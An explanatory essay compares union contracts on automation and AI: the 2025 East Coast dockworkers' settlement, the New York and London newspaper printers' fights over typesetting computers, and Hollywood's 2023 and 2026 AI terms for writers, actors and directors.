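By 2024 employers wanted more semi-automated rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard, and the dispute centered on them. The employers argued in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that ports were short of new land and had to move more cargo through their existing sites. Dennis Daggett, the ILA's executive vice president, replied in an essay quoted by Recycling Today that 95% of the cranes' work is fully automated and that the employers' real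 purpose was "job elimination".

About 45,000 dockers went on strike for three days in October 2024 (Fortune, 2025). They returned to work after the employers agreed to a 62% raise over six years, which takes the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The raise depended on a deal over automation by January 15, 2025, and the two sides extended the old contract until then. They reached a deal on January 8.

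ILA members approved the new contract on February 25 with nearly 99% in favour. It runs until September 30, 2030. Members voted on the raise and the machine rules together, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the crane terms. The two sides signed the contract on March 11 and a week later filed the settlement with the Federal Maritime Commission, which recorded it as the *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*.

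The contract treats different machines differently:

- Fully automated equipment: employers may not install anything "devoid of human interaction". The ban was already in the previous contract, as Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out, and the union kept it.
- Yard cranes: the baseline is one ILA worker for each rail-mounted or rubber-tired gantry crane. That person may work remotely if they oversee the complete handling process, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.
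- Ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off the ship: employers may not operate them by remote control.
- Clerical work: employers "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform it.

An employer that wants to introduce other new technology must take it to a joint New Technology Committee. If the union and the employers can't agree, the dispute goes to arbitration, so the ILA can delay a semi-automated crane but cannot veto it. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune that ports gained more leeway to modernize but would have to hire new workers when they did.

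Before the deal, the ILA said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive. It then claimed "full protections against automation" in *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). That overstates the contract, which allows new semi-automated cranes if workers are assigned to them. Still, the contract blocks far more automation than the West Coast agreement does. Labor Notes compares it with the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, where driverless trucks and cranes have replaced the operators. An East Coast employer could not build a terminal like that before October 2030 without the ILA's consent.

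If Daggett's figure is right, the person assigned to a yard crane will have little to do for most of a shift, so the crane rule preserves the job more than the work. The ILA hasn't defended every job this way. The gangs that load and unload container ships lost two people in 1996 and another in 1998, and the current contract keeps them at the smaller size. Those cuts could not include drivers or crane operators, the same group that the crane rule now protects.

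The ILA also had political support. Presidents had used injunctions to reopen the West Coast ports in 1971 and 2002, but in December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the ILA's leaders and publicly backed their opposition to automation. The union called his support a major boost.

### Checking compliance

Changes to a terminal's software are much harder for dockers to notice than a driverless truck, so the USMX contract gives a few senior clerks at each terminal read-only access to the computer system that runs it. They can look up who entered or changed information, which shows whether someone outside the union has been doing clerks' work. They also review major updates with management before installation, and if they can't agree, the update goes to the New Technology Committee. Security updates are exempt. At the gate, clerks must check each container against the appointment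 system by eye and in real time, not from a recording.

The clause that bans AI in clerical work also sends any technology that affects clerks' jobs to the committee. Its examples include optical character recognition, which reads container numbers from camera images, so employers can evidently still propose such systems despite the ban. The committee, and ultimately an arbitrator, decides whether a tool helps a clerk or performs a "clerical function".

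A work-preservation rule is also vulnerable to changes in ownership, because under the Supreme Court's test an employer can promise only work that it has the power to assign. Shipping lines used to own the chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers on the road, and ILA mechanics repaired them. A line that sells its chassis no longer decides who repairs them. The contract therefore allows a line to sell only to a buyer who agrees to keep using ILA mechanics until September 30, 2030, and to put the same condition in any later sale before that date. The buyer must also accept that a court may order it to comply. The rule can therefore bind a company that never bargained with the ILA.

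The union can ask for an outside audit of any technology that has been through the approval procedure. The two sides choose the auditor together, and the audit should begin within 60 days. If the auditor finds a breach, the terminal owes $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge a breach, the ILA "has the right to withhold labor".

A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, enough to pay the basic wages of about 28 full-time dockers at the top rate of $63 an hour. A terminal that expected a machine to replace many more dockers than that could find the fine worth paying, but it could not run for long without its remaining dockers.

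## A veto over new machines: newspaper printers in New York and London

New York's newspaper printers won a stronger term than either dockers' union. In 1965 their employers signed a contractual veto, a term in a collective agreement that bars an employer from introducing a kind of machine unless the union agrees. Unlike an outright ban, it lets the union consent later, on conditions the union sets. It is also stronger than the East Coast dockers' right to take new technology to a committee and then to an arbitrator, because no arbitrator can overrule the union's refusal. The New York printers kept their veto for nine years and then traded it away. London's printers had similar power over their employers, and in 1986 about 6,000 newspaper workers there lost their jobs trying to defend it.

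### Who ran the composing room

The New York printers worked in the composing room, where they turned reporters' copy into metal type. Their main tool was the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line of text from molten metal. They belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union (ITU), known as "Big Six". Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* describes the local as practically running the room. The foremen were union members, seniority decided who did which task, and a printer with a steady job could hire a substitute whenever he liked.

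Publishers in other cities brought in new equipment after the Second World War and fought bitter strikes over it. New York's publishers instead negotiated with Local 6 before they installed anything. This gave the union what Freeman calls a "virtual veto", years before it appeared in a contract.

The union had dealt differently with an earlier labour-saving method. A newspaper could cast an advertisement from a mat, a mould made from type that printers had set elsewhere, so when a department store advertised in several papers, only one composing room had to set the type. The ITU got publishers to agree that printers at the other papers would set the same advertisement again, in slack periods and at normal pay, although nobody would print from it. Printers called this type "bogus" and melted it down afterwards.

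The publishers argued that federal law forbade a union to demand pay for such work. The Supreme Court disagreed in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953). The Court called bogus wasteful but noted that it interfered little with real work, because the printers did it when they had nothing else to do. Under this arrangement, publishers could use mats but lost much of the saving in wages. By the early 1960s the right to reset outside type was costing New York's publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

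### 114 days without newspapers

The next threat was a punched paper tape that could operate a Linotype without a typist. One person at a news agency could prepare the tape for a page of share prices, and newspapers across the country could set type from it. New York's publishers wanted to use agency tape for their stock and financial tables. Time's *Labor* (1963) reported that Bertram Powers, the president of Local 6, wanted his members to control any automated typesetting machine and refused to bargain over bogus. He also wanted higher pay, a shorter week and a contract that expired on the same day as those of the other newspaper unions.

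The printers struck four papers on December 8, 1962, and the other publishers locked out their own employees in response. Both sides had the money to wait. Most of the papers had strike insurance, and ITU members around the country voted by almost three to one to give 3% of their earnings to the strike fund. When the publishers hinted in January that they might print without Local 6, the city's other unions sent 25,000 people to circle the New York Times building.

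The publishers' alliance broke first, when Dorothy Schiff, who owned the New York Post, left their association at the end of February. Her paper was back on sale on March 4. The other publishers settled later in March on terms from Theodore Kheel, the mayor's mediator. They could use tape within strict limits, but they could not lay anyone off because of it and had to share the savings with the unions. According to Vanity Fair, the pledge to share was open-ended, so the two sides still had to argue about the amount.

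### A veto in writing

In April 1965 the publishers gave Local 6 a veto over automation machinery. Time reported that autumn that Kheel considered the veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers. The publishers had recently lost 114 days of business to a strike, several of their papers were weak, and they probably doubted that they could survive another strike that long.

Schiff tested the veto almost at once, spending weeks trying to install a typesetting computer at the Post. Time's *Unions* reported that Local 6 demanded half of the wage savings. Schiff replied that the Post could not pay anything while its finances were so poor, and she got rid of the computer.

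Under a half share, a publisher gains only if a computer saves more than twice its own cost. Suppose that a computer cost $100,000 a year and saved $180,000 in wages. The paper would keep $90,000 of the saving and lose $10,000 a year on the machine. The union could therefore keep a computer out of the Post without opposing computers in principle, by demanding a price that the struggling paper couldn't afford.

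The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, struck the Times that September for the same veto. The strike lasted 25 days, but the Guild did not win the veto. The Times promised only that the Guild would keep its claim to jobs connected with new machines. Elmer Brown, the ITU's national president, had said that the Guild "cannot close a single newspaper by striking alone". He was talking about a rival union, but he had some evidence. His printers had recently helped to break a Guild strike in Albany by crossing its picket lines, and he had ordered them back to work during another Guild strike in Baltimore.

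The printers could also take a tougher line because they could look for work in the city's commercial print shops if a newspaper closed, while its reporters would have much more trouble finding other jobs. Kheel also thought the printers were misjudging their own interests. According to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC’s newspaper culture forever*, he said in 1965 that newspapers had to automate to survive, and that a secure paper would do more for its workers than any guarantee in a contract. Three of the weakened papers then merged, and the combined paper closed in May 1967. The strikes were only part of the reason, since the papers were also losing readers to television and the suburbs.

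### The Daily News prints without its printers

The veto covered only New York, so the companies that made typesetting computers could sell them elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, had been quick to install one, and many other papers converted during the 1960s. The machines therefore kept improving while New York's publishers waited. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to see the latest model at a Manhattan trade show, where a salesman told him that it could make unionized printers irrelevant.

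He found out in May 1974 that the salesman was right. Freeman writes that printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, managers produced the paper without them, and the company then locked them out for 18 days. Vanity Fair calls it a strike and says the paper could produce two million copies a day without its printers. Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer, also remembered it as a strike. In an interview that History Matters published as *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, she said that members of the other unions crossed the printers' lines and some did the printers' work. She had doubted that the printers would ever get back in.

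Powers settled with the Daily News and the Times that July, after 14 months of talks. His members voted with marbles, white for yes and black for no, and Time's *The Press* gives the count as 1,009 to 41 in favour. The contract was to run for eleven years. *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (McKenna, 1992), a later court ruling, and Freeman set out the terms:

- The two papers could introduce any technology they wanted. They could also ignore seniority when they assigned and retrained printers, abolish old work rules, and leave jobs empty when people left.
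- Every printer with a steady job, and every full-time substitute, had a job for life. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times.
- A printer who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus, and each one who stayed got a single six-month paid leave.
- Anyone who bought the Daily News had to take over the guarantees.

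This was a buyout, which Zalph called "kind of a miracle". Like the West Coast dockers' deal of 1960, it protected people already in the trade but not those who might have joined later.

The Times took four more years to convert. It set its last issue by Linotype on July 2, 1978, and ran 160 of the machines until then. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), it had first aimed to switch to computers in 1964.

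### What a job for life was worth

The guarantee worked well at the Times, which stayed in business. In 2012, 38 years after the vote, the paper still employed one of the covered printers.

The union declined much faster. By 1981 the Daily News had half as many printers as when the new system started, and Zalph thought they were doing almost double the work. Local 6 still had a contractual claim to certain tasks, but its members could no longer see who was doing them. In the old composing room, if anyone else touched a piece of metal type, printers chased them off the floor. Once reporters had their own terminals, they could correct a story, which was printers' work, without any printer knowing.

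The guarantee came under much more strain at the Daily News. The publisher Robert Maxwell bought the paper in 1991 and took over the guarantees, as the contract required, but his businesses collapsed that December and the paper filed for bankruptcy. It still had 167 printers with jobs for life, at an average age of 58½. A typical one was about 40 when he voted in 1974 and had since had 18 years of secure work.

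The bankruptcy judge, Brozman (1992), found in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* that the 167 printers cost the paper $9.3 million a year, more than its whole expected loss for 1992. The union said the paper needed 108 printers, while consultants said it needed 67 if other departments took on some of the work. A negotiator for Mortimer Zuckerman, who wanted to buy the paper, said that new equipment costing about $1.5 million would remove the need for any of them.

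No buyer would accept the guarantees, so the paper asked the court to cancel the contract. American bankruptcy law allows this if the employer has proposed only the changes it needs to survive, the union has refused them without good cause, and the balance of fairness clearly favours cancellation. The union had already offered to give up the lifetime guarantees in return for a gradual cut to 40 jobs and help with early retirement. Zuckerman wanted deeper and faster cuts. His last offer, made late on the night before the hearing, would have cut the number of jobs to 80 immediately and to 15 over about four years.

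Brozman cancelled the contract in October 1992. A district judge reversed her in December because Zuckerman had withdrawn his early-retirement offer too late for the union to respond. The union had asked what a lifetime guarantee meant if nobody honoured it. Writing for the appeals court in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*, Cardamone (1992) answered that "nothing is forever today" and restored Brozman's decision, on condition that the retirement offer was renewed.

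Zuckerman's package for the printers was worth about $30 million, roughly what the job guarantees cost in three years. Without the bankruptcy, the guarantees could have run until 2012. The promise of a job for life depended on one company, so it could lose most of its value when that company ran out of money.

Detroit's printers made a better bargain in 1999. Their union was one of six that had struck the city's two newspapers in 1995, and the papers had kept many of the strikers out since 1997. CWA, the communications union that the ITU had joined, reported a ten-year contract that offered early retirement to about 90 printers with lifetime job guarantees. Each could take $70,000 and free health cover for five years or until the age of 70, whichever came first. The payment was only slightly more than the $61,725 a year that each unneeded printer had cost the Daily News in 1992. But printers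 could turn the offer down and keep their jobs.

### The Times of London closes for a year

London's newspaper unions had as much control over production as Local 6 did, and more of that control rested on custom. The typesetters belonged to the National Graphical Association (NGA). The people who distributed the papers and many of the less skilled production workers belonged to the Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT).

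The owners of The Times and The Sunday Times had bought computer typesetting equipment and wanted journalists and advertising staff to type straight into it. The NGA insisted that only its members could type text for printing, which meant typing everything a second time. The owners offered higher pay and no compulsory redundancies. When the talks failed, they stopped publishing both papers on December 1, 1978, hoping the unions would give way.

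The owners had no other way to print the papers. In April 1979 they tried to produce a weekly edition of The Times in West Germany, but gave up after one issue when protesters gathered at the plant. They resumed publication in November 1979 with the NGA's members still in control of the keyboards. Early in 1981 they sold both papers to Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already published The Sun and the News of the World.

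### Wapping

Murdoch prepared a replacement printing plant before he confronted the unions. News International fitted out the site at Wapping, in London's docklands, and let the unions think it was for a new evening paper called the London Post. By the summer of 1985 the site had razor wire, closed-circuit television and special passes, according to the Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper that supported the strikers. The leaders of SOGAT and the NGA did not meet the company about the plant until late August.

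By January 1986 News International had a substitute for each thing the print unions could withhold.

- Production: members of the electricians' union, the EETPU, could run the plant. Their union had supplied many of the recruits.
- Journalism: most of the company's journalists went to work at Wapping, although their own union told them not to.
- Delivery: railway workers could have refused to carry the papers, so the company switched to vans from the haulier TNT, whose drivers had no union, as CPBML, a small communist party, recounts.

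News International demanded flexible working and a no-strike clause at its new plant in Wapping. SOGAT and the NGA balloted their members, as the law required, and nearly 6,000 people went on strike on January 24. The company dismissed them immediately and moved all four of its main papers to Wapping.

The company chose the moment on legal advice. Under a 1978 Act, workers dismissed during a strike generally could not claim unfair dismissal, as long as the employer dismissed all the strikers. They also lost their redundancy pay, and the encyclopedia article *Wapping dispute* puts the company's saving at an estimated £40 million. Holding a proper ballot did not change this. Trippier (1986), in *1986 Speech on the Wapping Printing Dispute*, gave the government's view that strikers break their contracts of employment and put their jobs at risk, even after a lawful vote.

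The unions' remaining hope was to stop the papers from reaching readers. SOGAT's members at newspaper wholesalers refused to handle Murdoch's titles. This was secondary action (industrial action by workers whose employer is not a party to the dispute), most of which Parliament had made unlawful in 1980. A second Act, in 1982, let employers pursue a union's funds. Less than three weeks after the strike began, a court fined SOGAT £25,000 and seized its funds for defying an order to call off the boycott. The fine was small for a union of that size, but the seizure was far more serious because SOGAT could not spend its money until it obeyed, which it did in May.

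The courts also defined a dispute narrowly. *Aftermath of defeat*, a Marxist account of the period, describes an earlier case in which journalists were in dispute with a newspaper company. The judges held that the dispute did not extend to the newspaper's sister printing company, although the two companies had the same directors and shareholders. A publisher could therefore make a strike harder to spread by putting its printing and distribution into separate companies.

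The strikers picketed for over a year but never stopped the papers for long. In June 1986 they voted down a compensation offer from the company. Tony Dubbins, who had led the NGA, later told a seminar recorded by History & Policy (2011) that they were defeated partly because the old separation between craft and non-craft unions had kept printers divided when they most needed unity.

### Replacement capacity

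When a contract that gives a union a veto over new machines expires, the employer can refuse to renew the veto. To keep it, the union must be able to stop production by striking, so the veto lasts only as long as the employer lacks replacement capacity.

A machine is only one part of that capacity. Years before the 1962 strike, The New York Times rehearsed for a typographers' strike by hiring 350 typists and other extra staff, at about $20,000 a week, and typing its pages on a kind of office typewriter. Time's *The Press* reported that the result looked almost the same as the ordinary paper, but the Times printed only a few hundred copies. So New York's publishers had a crude substitute for typesetters well before computers, but they also needed pressmen, drivers and electricians to come to work. Those workers' unions supported the printers in 1963, but some of their members did the printers'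 jobs in 1974.

An employer also has to get its product to customers. The Daily News kept printing when nearly all its unions stopped work in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that only the typographers' union, whose 200 members had jobs for life, stayed out of the dispute. But circulation fell by 70%, and the paper lost $800,000 a day for five months. Its owner then paid Maxwell about $60 million to take it over. News International avoided such a drop in circulation with its vans and the court order against SOGAT's boycott.

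A union can lose its bargaining power without noticing, because an employer can build up the capacity to replace its workers while the veto is still in force. The veto at New York's papers did not affect the engineers improving the machines for customers elsewhere. At an AI developer, the staff who might object to a new model are building the tool that could replace them.

### Why New York's printers were paid

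Local 6 gave up its veto just after the Daily News had shown that it could print without typographers, yet the printers got surprisingly good terms. This was probably because the Times wasn't ready to print without them. It employed 810 of the 1,785 guaranteed workers and needed people to run its Linotypes until 1978. The contract covered both papers and gave them the right to make the change, along with four years of the printers' cooperation during it. It might also have been hard to keep a newspaper running for long with only managers and members of other unions.

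News International did not need such cooperation because it converted in a separate building, with other workers, and opened the plant when it was finished. On January 24, the old workforce had only a promise not to picket left to bargain with.

British law made dismissal cheap, and it helps to explain why the London workers lost their redundancy pay and why SOGAT lost control of its money. But News International would have had little reason to keep the printers under American law either. American employers cannot dismiss strikers, but they can hire permanent replacements, as the Daily News did in 1990. American unions also face a ban on most secondary action.

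The unions' timing probably mattered more. Powers made his deal within weeks of learning that the Daily News could print without his union, while the New York Times still needed his members. The NGA had its best chance in 1978 and 1979, when The Times in London could not publish without NGA members and was offering pay and job security for the right to use the new machines. The union kept control of the keyboards instead, and by 1986 News International had no reason to repeat the offer.

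## Permission with conditions: AI terms in Hollywood contracts

Hollywood's unions cannot veto AI the way New York's printers could veto a typesetting computer. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118, and both won contracts that allow studios to use generative AI on certain terms. In 2026 they extended those terms without a strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* argues that no union could have negotiated an outright ban by then, because studios were already experimenting with the tools.

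Three unions negotiated these contracts: the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the Directors Guild of America (DGA), and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers. The studios compete with one another but bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP).

Their contracts attach four kinds of condition to the use of AI:

- Consent: the studio needs a particular person's agreement before it uses AI in a certain way.
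- Pay: the studio may use AI but must pay a worker as if that person had done the work.
- Disclosure: the studio must tell a worker which material came from AI.
- Notice: the studio must tell the union what it is doing, and the union can then ask to discuss it or bargain over it.

Consent is the strongest of these terms because the person can say no. Under a notice requirement, the union gets information and a meeting, but the studio can usually go ahead afterward.

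### The writers' terms of 2023

Writers feared that studios would have AI produce first drafts and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than writing a script from scratch. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), from a Harvard law journal, quotes Mike Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, who feared that studios might go further and tell writers "we don't need you" before the next negotiations in 2026.

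The contract that ended the strike has four main terms on AI. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describe them:

- Text from an AI system is not "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work.
- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material must say so.
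- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaches the contract or the law.

Under the rule on literary material, a draft written by AI doesn't count as a script. If a studio has a chatbot write a first draft and then hires a writer to fix it, the studio has to pay the writer for a first draft, not the lower rate for a rewrite. One writer told LAist that AI text could not be treated like a book he was hired to adapt.

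The studio can use the chatbot but still has to pay the writer in full, so the rule works like the newspaper printers' right to reset outside type. It wastes less labour than resetting did, because the studio gets a real draft for its money. But none of the four terms requires a studio to hire a writer.

### Copies of real actors

The actors' main worry was that a studio could scan them once and then do without them. Their 2023 contract regulates digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) contains the full terms.

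A studio that wants to make a replica of an actor it has hired must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent. The actor must sign or initial that consent separately from the rest of the employment contract. To put the replica in new scenes, the studio needs the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. It needs no further consent if the scene stays substantially as the actor performed it or as it was scripted.

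The studio must also pay the actor for the days that the replica replaces. If it hires an actor for one day and uses a replica in scenes that would have taken five more, it owes the actor for those five days too. The studio estimates the number of days itself, in good faith and using objective criteria.

This rule best protects actors on short engagements. Some actors receive a fee that covers a longer period, and the studio can use their replicas within that period at no extra charge. In the contract's example, an actor with a major role in an hour-long television episode works for three days, and the studio can use a replica for the equivalent of another three days without paying more.

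If the studio wants the replica for a different film, it must ask again and negotiate a separate payment. It generally cannot get this consent at the time of hiring, when the actor might lose the job by refusing. The exception is a planned series of films, such as a trilogy, if the studio describes the use in each one. An actor's consent continues after death unless the actor limited it.

The contract also bars studios from scanning background actors (extras) to avoid hiring them, and from using replicas to fill the places in a scene reserved for union extras. This work-preservation rule keeps some jobs for people even if all of them would agree to a scan.

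### Actors who never existed

The 2023 contract defines a synthetic performer as an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor, is not recognizable as any real one, and does not have a human voice behind it. Consent cannot protect actors from such a character because there is no particular actor to ask for permission or to pay.

A studio that used a synthetic performer in place of a human had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant the studio could bargain in good faith and still conclude that it owed nothing. If the studio failed to give notice or bargain, an arbitrator could award only money.

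The issue became more pressing in 2025, when the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood attracted wide publicity. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a studio that used a synthetic performer would pay into a union fund whatever it would have paid a human in the role. The tax would have removed any saving on actors' pay, whereas the East Coast dockers' container royalty still left the shipping lines a saving.

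Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the tax because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for its members. Studios generally resist contract terms on technology they have not yet used. But that is when a union has to offer the least in return for such terms, because no studio would have to give up anything it already does.

SAG-AFTRA instead accepted a test for the use of synthetic performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers "do not intend" to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. They also agree to a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than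 a human actor would have earned.

The comparison with replicas is the strongest part of the test. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that the two differ very little in what they can do. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would therefore have to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor could not perform it.

Other wording is weaker because it states what producers intend, which is harder to breach than a promise. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that the two sides never agreed on a definition of "significant additional value." Saving money seems unlikely to count as value to the film itself, but an arbitrator may have to decide.

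### What else changed in 2026

The writers settled first, with a memorandum of agreement dated April 4. The WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38% in favour). It runs until May 1, 2030. The actors reached a deal on May 2 and approved it in early June with 91.42% in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Their contract expires on June 30, 2030. All three unions accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three-year ones.

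Schur's fear had not come true by 2026, when the studios still needed writers enough to sign a new contract with them. In its summary of the deal, the WGA (2026) describes the health fund as a key focus and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to it. AI was not the writers' main concern, but the guild kept all its AI terms from 2023 and added one on licences for AI training.

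The contract also sets a new minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one" rewrite of a high-budget film, in which the writer replaces nearly all of an existing script. This may help writers indirectly, because it raises the pay for work similar to what they feared AI would leave them.

The actors made more changes to their AI terms, and several closed gaps in the 2023 rules on replicas:

- Scans: the old definition covered replicas that studios made with the actor's physical participation. Studios can now build one from ordinary footage, so the new contract covers those too.
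- Scripts: a studio could alter a performance without asking if it stayed within what was "scripted". That now means a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene, so a studio cannot rely on a later rewrite.
- Dubbing: studios could use a replica to make an actor speak another language without consent. For films that start shooting from July 2027, they will have to ask.
- Outside replicas: studios already needed consent to use a replica of someone they had not hired for the film. They must now also pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a live actor would get them.

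A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the contract and accept arbitration. The East Coast dockers' rule on chassis sales binds a buyer in much the same way.

The contract also limits the studios' ability to replace striking actors. During a strike, a studio may not use an actor's replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio might have used a replica to finish a striking actor's film. However, according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, the ban covers replicas but not synthetics, so it would not stop a studio from replacing strikers with synthetic characters if it could make convincing ones.

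### Selling scripts and performances as training data

The new term on AI training in the writers' contract gave writers neither control over training licences nor a share of the money from them. Early reports made the term sound stronger. NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) said the contract was expected to include rules on licensing for AI training, which a reader could have taken to mean that writers would control the licences or be paid from them.

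The WGA (2026) memorandum requires a studio that licenses scripts for AI training to notify the guild in writing. The guild may then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", and may have to keep what it learns confidential. The studio doesn't need the guild's consent and doesn't have to pay writers anything.

The duty to notify the guild applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial, publicly available system that creates new material. The clause doesn't require notice if a studio trains its own model, licenses scripts to a sister company, or gives them away, or if an AI developer scrapes scripts from the internet without a licence. The duty arises when the studio "grants a license", so the notice may arrive after the deal is done, although some press accounts suggested that studios had to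 notify the guild in advance.

Even the WGA's own *Know Your Rights* is imprecise about payment. It says companies must give members written notice "including any remuneration for writers", but the contract makes payment only a topic for discussion. The A.V. Club came closer to the contract's terms when it said licensing would become "slightly more onerous".

The clause may still be useful because in 2023 the guild reserved the right to argue that training on scripts breaches the contract. To use that right, it first has to know that a studio has sold the scripts. The new clause also preserves the guild's right under federal law to request information it needs to enforce the AI terms.

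The actors' contract has almost the same clause for recorded performances. That clause replaces a 2023 promise to meet regularly about payment, "if any", for using performances to train systems that create synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA seems to have done better with advertisers. Its *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) claims the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI models.

### Who directs a computer

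Directors, by contrast, tried to keep authority over what AI produces. Their 2023 contract barred generative AI from replacing duties that DGA members perform, according to Playback's *DGA ratifies new contract, will not join WGA on picket lines*. This is closer to a work-preservation rule than a conditional permission, because a studio cannot satisfy it by paying or notifying someone.

The guild kept that rule in 2026. The DGA (2026) said it confirms that its members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". The guild also won an employer-funded programme to improve members' skills, and control for directors over AI-generated footage. Studios must tell the guild when they license directors' work for AI training, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios*. Members approved the deal in late June, and it runs until June 30, 2030, like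 the actors' contract.

*Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a DGA guide for television directors, says "footage is footage", meaning that the director of an episode directs all of it, whether the images come from a camera or a computer. A studio may not use generative AI in the creative elements of a production without consulting the director.

Consultation is weaker than consent, since the director can object but may be overruled. The rule also protects the director's job better than those of the cast and crew. An episode with no sets, no camera crew and few actors would still need a director, and would comply with this contract if the studio met the other terms.

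### Casting an AI-generated night porter

Suppose a studio is making a thriller in which a hotel night porter appears in six scenes, and it wants to generate the porter's face, body and voice with AI instead of hiring an actor. The studio would have to take the following steps.

1. Check whether the porter counts as a synthetic. He does if viewers would take him for a human actor, he isn't recognizable as anyone real, nobody voices him, and no actor has the role. A talking dragon would not count, because the 2023 contract left studios free to generate non-human characters as they always had. If the studio used a star's name and facial feature in the prompt and the result was recognizable, it would need that star's consent.
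2. Prepare a case for significant additional value. This is hard for a man who hands over room keys. It would be easier if the plot revealed that the porter was himself an artificial being, which is close to one of Crabtree-Ireland's own examples of what a producer might argue.
3. Notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process, including arbitration if necessary, to take about a month. The studio has to fit that into its schedule for the cast, crew and locations.
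4. Consult the director, who will direct the porter's scenes like any others. If a chatbot has drafted the porter's lines, the studio must also tell any writer to whom it gives them.
5. Reach an agreement with the union, drop the porter, or go ahead and risk arbitration. If a human would have earned $20,000 for the role, the union could ask for more than $20,000.

The union can delay the use of the porter and make it more expensive, but it cannot veto it. The Association of Talent Agents' summary mentions damages but not an order to remove the character from the film. A studio that plans ahead can also manage a month's delay.

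The studio might do better to hire an actor for one day and, with the actor's consent, use a replica for the remaining scenes. If those scenes would have taken seven more days, the studio would normally owe the actor eight days' pay in total. It would save little on wages but might save on sets, travel and scheduling. The contract encourages studios to choose this option, which still gives a human actor the role and the income.

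A cheaper option is to hire a person to voice the porter. A character with a human voice is not a synthetic under the definition, even if AI generates everything the audience sees. The studio would have to hire the voice actor on union terms, but the definition alone would not require it to justify replacing the actor's body with AI.

### Enforcement so far

SAG-AFTRA's longest fight over AI has been in video games, where performers work under a separate contract. They were on strike for almost 11 months, from July 26, 2024, until the union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025. The two sides had agreed on pay well before then, but disagreement over AI prevented a deal.

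One remaining dispute was over old recordings. In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA (2025) published its proposals alongside the employers'. The union wanted the AI terms to cover any new use of a performer's voice or likeness, regardless of when the performer recorded it. The employers wanted to cover only recordings made after the new contract took effect. Game companies hold large archives of recorded dialogue, and the employers' version would have let them keep making replicas from those archives without meeting the new conditions.

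The union argued that its other contracts already worked this way. The 2023 film contract partly supports this. Its rules for replicas of hired actors applied only to new employment contracts, but studios needed consent for any new film that used a replica of an actor they had not hired, whatever recordings they had used to make the replica.

Members approved the video-game settlement in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and performers can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. The film actors won protection against replicas in a strike a year later.

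In May 2025, during the strike, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB over an AI Darth Vader in the game Fortnite. Players could talk to the character, which answered in a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died in 2024, and his family had approved the use. SAG-AFTRA accused Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite's owner Epic Games, of replacing performers' work without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain.

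The approval of Jones's family did not settle the matter because other actors had imitated his Vader in earlier games. Consent protects the person a company copies but not the people who would otherwise have got the job, and the union needs notice and bargaining to protect them. The union based its charge on the general duty to bargain under labour law, not on an AI clause in a contract.

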